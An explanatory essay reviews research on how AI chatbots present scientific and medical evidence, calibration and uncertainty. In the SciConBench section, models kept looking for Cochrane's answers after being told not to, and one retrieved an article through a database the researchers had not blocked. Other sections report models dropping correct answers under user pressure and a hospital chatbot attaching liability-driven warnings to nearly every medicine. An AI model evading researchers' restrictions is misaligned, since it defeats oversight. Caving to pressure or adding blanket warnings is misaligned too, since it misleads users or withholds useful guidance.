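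In the test that McNeil cites, the chatbots' tone hardly changed between subjects they answered mostly well and subjects they answered mostly badly. The researchers questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in February 2025, and two experts in each subject rated the answers. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that 30% of the 250 answers were somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

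CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* gives standardised scores by subject, with higher scores meaning worse answers. The chatbots scored −2.6 on vaccines and −2.1 on cancer, compared with +1.3 on stem cells, +3.7 on athletic performance and +4.4 on nutrition. They answered nearly everything confidently and with few caveats, so readers could not have told from the tone that the nutrition answers were worse than the vaccine answers. Only Meta AI ever declined to answer, once on anabolic steroids and once on alternative cancer treatments.

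About four in five of the highly problematic answers came from open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list. A chatbot asked for a list of treatments will probably name several, even if only one has good evidence behind it.

The test probably overstates how often ordinary users get bad answers, because its questions were deliberately leading. All five companies have also released newer models. The good results on vaccines are consistent with those of *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, which found that four chatbots of about the same age gave incomplete answers but no incorrect information.

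### AI agents and new Cochrane reviews

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, ran a harder test of whether AI systems can reach the same conclusions as experts who have just reviewed the evidence. They introduced SciConBench, a benchmark of about 9,200 questions from Cochrane reviews, and tested eight systems on 268 reviews that were too recent to be in the models' training data. Each system wrote a one-paragraph conclusion, which other models split into single facts and compared with the review.

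The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that the review contradicts. Recall is the share of the facts in the review's conclusion that the system covers. If a system states ten facts, and the review supports six and contradicts one, the system's precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the system also covers four of the ten facts in the review's conclusion, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.46.

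| System | From memory | With web search | With web search, but Cochrane's reviews blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| o3-deep-research | | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (a later test) | | | 0.41 |

Search helped mainly when it could find the review itself. With the reviews blocked, GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than it had from memory. This suggests that relying on a good review is better than relying on a model's own synthesis, at least for these models. Jung writes in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that the models searched for Cochrane's answers even after the researchers told them not to. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recalled a review's identification number and used it to fetch the article from a database that the researchers hadn't thought to block.

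Access to the reviews didn't prevent mistakes. Jung and colleagues also put the 268 questions to three products that people already use, without blocking access to the reviews. At least one fact contradicted the review in 56% of answers from Google AI Overview, 59% from Google AI Mode and 51% from OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors. These percentages can be high even when few facts contradict the review, because long answers contain many facts. If an answer contains 20 facts and each has a 5% chance of contradicting the review, 64% of answers will contain at least one contradiction.

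An answer can also get a low F1 when most of it is true, because true statements that the review doesn't mention count against precision. The labels are uncertain too, as two doctors who labelled the same facts agreed on only 69% of them. The kinds of mistake are more informative than the score. When the researchers read 20 logs in detail, 18 contained errors in combining the evidence, such as overstating the certainty of "very uncertain" evidence or inventing the size of an effect. Only 6 contained errors in search or source selection.

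GPT-6.1 Sol's higher score suggests that newer models are improving, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. But even the newest models in the test scored no higher than 0.49 on precision, recall or F1 with the reviews blocked.

### Matching the IPCC's confidence labels

The IPCC's reports allow a more direct test of calibration, because their authors attach a level of confidence to thousands of statements. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, removed the labels from 300 of these statements and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high confidence. The best model without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for three educated non-experts and 25% for random guessing.

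Nearly all the models overestimated the IPCC's confidence in the statements on average, especially those it had labelled low or medium confidence. Some of this would happen with any model that can't tell the statements apart, because it would overrate the weakest and underrate the strongest. But those errors alone needn't raise the average, so the models also seem to have been overconfident.

Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as Lacombe and colleagues let it reason for longer, and beyond a modest amount, more reasoning stopped helping or did harm. This is possibly because a model without new information can keep producing arguments for its first impression and treat each one as further evidence. The result comes mainly from one model, which Google has since replaced, so it may not hold for Gemini 4.

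With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues concluded that access to evidence matters more than the length of reasoning. But the IPCC prints each label in brackets at the end of the sentence, so the model may often have found the answer instead of the evidence, as the systems in SciConBench tried to do. The result is encouraging for people who ask about statements the IPCC has graded, but it provides little evidence about questions nobody has graded, such as most questions about supplements.

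A model also needs to notice when a question is open. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DEBATEQA*, found that 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generally recognised debatable questions but varied in how many of the competing views they covered. But the benchmark doesn't separate unsettled questions from publicly disputed ones. For example, it treats how crop circles form as debatable and lists the view that extraterrestrials left them as signs. A model that answered only that people make them would score worse for not mentioning a debate.

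### Summaries that claim more than the study did

Models can also overstate evidence when they have the study in front of them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes:

- a statement about the people in the study becomes a statement about a whole group
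- the past tense becomes the present ("lowered" becomes "lowers")
- a finding becomes a recommendation

One trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the doses, the 26-week duration and the comparison with placebo, and "safe" goes beyond the trial's conclusion.

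The next table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contain at least one generalised conclusion. For the last column, the model was also told not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request that warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | |
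| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The warning backfired for every model in the table that received it, except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, but they didn't test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

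The models also did worse than people. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in their summaries of full articles as in summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

Some of these changes are harmless. Few readers would be misled by "is associated with" in place of "was associated with", and a broader claim may be true even if the researchers were too cautious to make it. The figures therefore measure how faithful the summaries were, not how often they were wrong. Peters and Chin-Yee found more generalising in most of the newer models they tested, but even those date from March 2025 or earlier, so the results can't show whether the trend has continued.

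### Guessing and declining to answer

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has more recent figures on how often models guess on factual questions they can't answer correctly. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). All four models date from the autumn of 2026, so the differences between companies are still current.

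The rates measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, not what share of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models both guess on half of the questions they can't answer, but one knows the answer to 80 questions in 100 and the other to 40. The first gives 90 answers, of which 10 (11%) are wrong. The second gives 70 answers, of which 30 (43%) are wrong. A model could also reach a rate of zero by never answering. The test is about facts, so a model that admits it doesn't know an obscure date may still overstate the evidence for magnesium.

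In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) found that withholding low-confidence answers substantially reduced errors for all six models they tested. The models broke scientific claims into smaller conditions, and a separate program checked each condition against the evidence. If the program's confidence fell below a threshold, the system gave no answer. Accuracy varied only modestly between the models.

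In an invented example, a model is right on 95% of 60 questions and 55% of another 40. It makes 21 errors (3 + 18) if it answers all 100 and 3 if it answers only the first 60, but then 40 people get no answer. Abdaljalil and colleagues assume that this has no downside, but many of the 40 would look elsewhere and might find a supplement seller. For a question like the one about magnesium, it is usually better to give the answer and say how weak the evidence is.

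### When users dispute the evidence

A well-worded first answer is of little use if the model abandons it as soon as someone objects. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to such pressure, using 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, a government report whose authors grade their confidence in each claim. The researchers asked 19 open models to choose the right grade. Sometimes the user also stated a wrong grade, questioned the right one, or said that leading climate scientists disagreed with it.

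Mistral-7B chose the right grade 52.9% of the time when nobody objected, but only 4.3% of the time when the user cited leading scientists. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 50.5% to 7.4%. Llama-3.1-8B started at 31.8% and fell only to 28.3% when the user cited the scientists, but it fell to 14.7% when the user simply asked whether it was sure. A stranger's report that unnamed scientists disagree is weak evidence, so some movement would be reasonable, but not a drop as large as Mistral's or Qwen's.

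Evidence helped some models resist the user's pressure. With the user still citing scientists, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose to 38.1% when it was given a description of the research, and to 58.6% when it was also given the researchers' account of how confident they were. That account practically contains the answer, so 58.6% isn't impressive. In the Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families, adding a list of research gaps made models more likely to give in. Apparently, an honest description of uncertainty can lead a model, and perhaps a person, to drop a sound conclusion.

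All 19 models are small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. Their results are more useful for deciding what to test in current models than for predicting how current models behave.

Answers can also change when nobody has objected. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, says that many answers were reliable and that the chatbots did not repeat the main false claims on sensitive civic questions. But some answers changed from day to day or presented old information as current, and some applied one UK nation's rules to all four.

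### Fringe physics

Default models seem to handle fringe science fairly well. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 about gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant, a number in quantum physics that nobody has derived from theory. Two physicists rated most of its answers 7 to 9 out of 10. For example, when asked whether a closed mathematical expression gives the constant, it answered that no valid one exists.

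The researchers then built two versions of the chatbot using OpenAI's ordinary customisation tools. They gave each one ten papers from viXra, an archive of mostly unorthodox work, and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream physics. Selecting the papers took about ten hours per topic. When asked the same question about the constant, the customised version said there were several such expressions, and both physicists gave its answer zero. A user who didn't know about the chatbot's instructions would have no warning.

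The chatbot followed its instructions, so this shows what a developer or business can do. It doesn't show that a user could talk GPT-5.1 into fringe physics.

### Evidence or habit

Collins and colleagues think that default models give mainstream answers because mainstream text dominates the internet on technical subjects. They also asked a group of models to write up an imaginary discovery in which LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, detected a black hole and a neutron star of ten solar masses. Neutron stars can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two models identified this error, and none identified that LIGO couldn't have detected the supposed black hole. The models mostly failed to apply the physics themselves, which they needed to do because they had little text about this invented event to repeat.

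A model can therefore keep a correct answer when users object simply because it always gives that answer. In the climate test, for example, the assessment grades 53.9% of the claims "high", so a program that always answered "high" would score 53.9% however much users objected. It would look more reliable than Mistral-7B without reading the claims.

Testing for this requires new evidence as well as objections:

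| What the user adds | A model that follows the evidence | A model that repeats by habit | A model that gives in to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't believe that" | Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer | Changes it |
| A large, well-run study with a different result | Adjusts its answer | Keeps its answer | Changes it |

How far a model should adjust its answer depends on how much researchers already know. A new trial of magnesium with 1,000 participants would be more than three times as large as the three trials in older people and the 2025 trial combined, so it should largely determine the answer. A study of vaccines and autism with 1,000 children would add less than 0.2% to the number of children in the Danish MMR study alone, so it should change almost nothing. A model that adjusted equally in both cases would be reacting to the latest message without weighing it against the existing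 evidence.

### What readers infer from the wording

People tend to overestimate how likely a model's answer is to be right. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) had people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each was correct, then compared these estimates with the probabilities the models had assigned. When the answers used the models' usual wording, people overestimated their accuracy, and their estimates were worse than the models' probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate.

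Both problems shrank when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's probability. The three models are old, but the finding is mostly about readers, who have changed less than the models. A current model may estimate its own reliability well but fail to convey this to readers because it explains everything in the same fluent tone.

Words alone are a poor way to convey a probability. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found that people in 24 countries read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers next to the words helped. A reader who has never seen the IPCC's definition of "very likely" (at least 90%) can therefore take a strong finding to be weaker than it is.

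*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while saying vaguely that the figure could be higher or lower reduced it more. These findings are relevant to developers, who may worry that people will stop trusting a model that admits uncertainty.

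Lowering readers' trust in a model can also be a good result. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. People still accepted some wrong answers, so expressing uncertainty isn't a substitute for accurate answers from the model.

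### Whether stating a consensus changes beliefs

Telling people that scientists agree on a claim raises their estimate of that agreement much more than their own belief in the claim. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message about the consensus raised people's estimates of expert agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and their belief in the scientific claim by 0.12. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern among more than 10,000 people, and little or no effect on support for public action.

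A small change in belief can still affect what people do. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, surveyed Czech doctors and found that 90% trusted the vaccines, while the public's most common guess was 50%. Telling a randomly chosen group of people the true figure raised their vaccination rate by about four percentage points, and the difference lasted for months.

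Explaining the evidence may change beliefs more than reporting agreement does. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo discussed a conspiracy theory with people who believed it and responded to their particular reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. The comparison with consensus messages is loose, because a conversation takes longer than reading one sentence and the topics were different. But a model answering a question about vaccines can give both the consensus and the reasons for it.

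### Cautious advice in a Chinese hospital

These experiments mostly measured beliefs, but *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured behavior in a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a Chinese public hospital. The researchers gave a random half of certain doctors' patients access to a chatbot before the appointment, and 17% of those given access used it.

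The chatbot was much more cautious about medicines than about tests. It attached a warning, for example about side effects or self-medication, to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to developers' fear of liability, because a bad drug recommendation is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than an unnecessary test is.

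Patients with access to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription, from a base of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a base of 23%. Since only 17% used the chatbot, the estimated effects on those who did are larger, at 27 and 16 points. In smaller surveys, patients with access also said they were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, though some of these estimates are imprecise.

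The experiment doesn't show whether patients were better off. Chinese doctors often overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, and patients with access didn't return to the hospital more often in the next two weeks. But antibiotics clearly work for many bacterial infections, while the evidence for many traditional remedies is thin, and the chatbot warned about both at nearly the same rate. A warning about side effects can be appropriate for an effective drug, but patients who hear one about nearly every medicine learn very little about which ones work.

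### Which error is worse

A model can mislead people by overstating weak evidence or by casting doubt on strong evidence. If developers change the tone of every answer to reduce one of these errors, they will increase the other. Suppose the majority view is right on 98% of settled claims and 60% of unsettled ones. The next table shows how much a uniform tone adds to a model's Brier score, compared with stating the right probability for each kind of claim.

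| Share of questions that are settled | Always 95% sure | Always 75% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.062 | 0.038 |
| 70% | 0.037 | 0.044 |
| 90% | 0.013 | 0.050 |

Constant confidence does better than constant hedging only if more than about two thirds of questions are settled. Each has some downside whatever the share of settled questions, and nobody knows what that share is for real chatbot users.

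Some errors do more harm than others, but the table treats them all as equally harmful. If a model overstates the evidence for magnesium, most people lose a little money. If it makes parents doubt the MMR vaccine, their children may catch measles and pass it on. Overstating weak evidence can be just as dangerous if it leads someone to give up a better treatment, as when a cancer patient takes ivermectin instead of chemotherapy.

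In the tests described here, overstating weak evidence is the more common error. Models overrated the IPCC's weaker findings, left out the limits of studies and presented very uncertain evidence as firmer than it was. Their answers about vaccines were mostly good. Models seem to cast doubt on solid evidence less often, unless a user pushes them to, but each case probably does more harm on subjects like vaccines. Adding a disclaimer to every answer would be a poor remedy because it would weaken the answers that are already good.

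### Two answers

A model could answer a question about whether magnesium helps people sleep like this:

> Magnesium may help you sleep a little, but the evidence is weak. Two small trials compared it with a placebo in 55 older people with insomnia. Those taking magnesium fell asleep about 17 minutes sooner, but with so few people, the true figure could easily be quite different. A 2025 trial of 155 adults found a small improvement that might not show up in a repeat trial. Most papers point towards a benefit, but a single large trial could change the answer. If your kidneys are healthy, magnesium is cheap to try for a few weeks. If you have kidney disease, it's safer to ask your doctor first.

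And it could answer a question about whether vaccines cause autism like this:

> No. Researchers in several countries have used different methods to look for a link, in studies covering millions of children, and the good studies haven't found one. A Danish study of 657,461 children found no more autism among those who had the MMR vaccine than among those who hadn't. The idea came from a 1998 paper about 12 children, which the journal later retracted. The CDC's website has said since November 2025 that studies haven't ruled out a link, but no new research prompted that change.

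The magnesium answer gives the majority view, then the reasons to doubt it. Its numbers show readers how little evidence there is, which a general remark such as "more research is needed" wouldn't do. It also includes what could change the answer, so nobody should feel deceived if a large trial finds no benefit.

The vaccine answer starts with a plain "no", gives its reasons, and has no general disclaimer. It mentions the CDC page because many readers will have seen it and might otherwise think the model had missed it. It leaves out the Danish study's margin of error, which many people would take as a sign of doubt. If someone asks whether scientists have really ruled out a link, the model should give that margin and explain how small any remaining effect would have to be.
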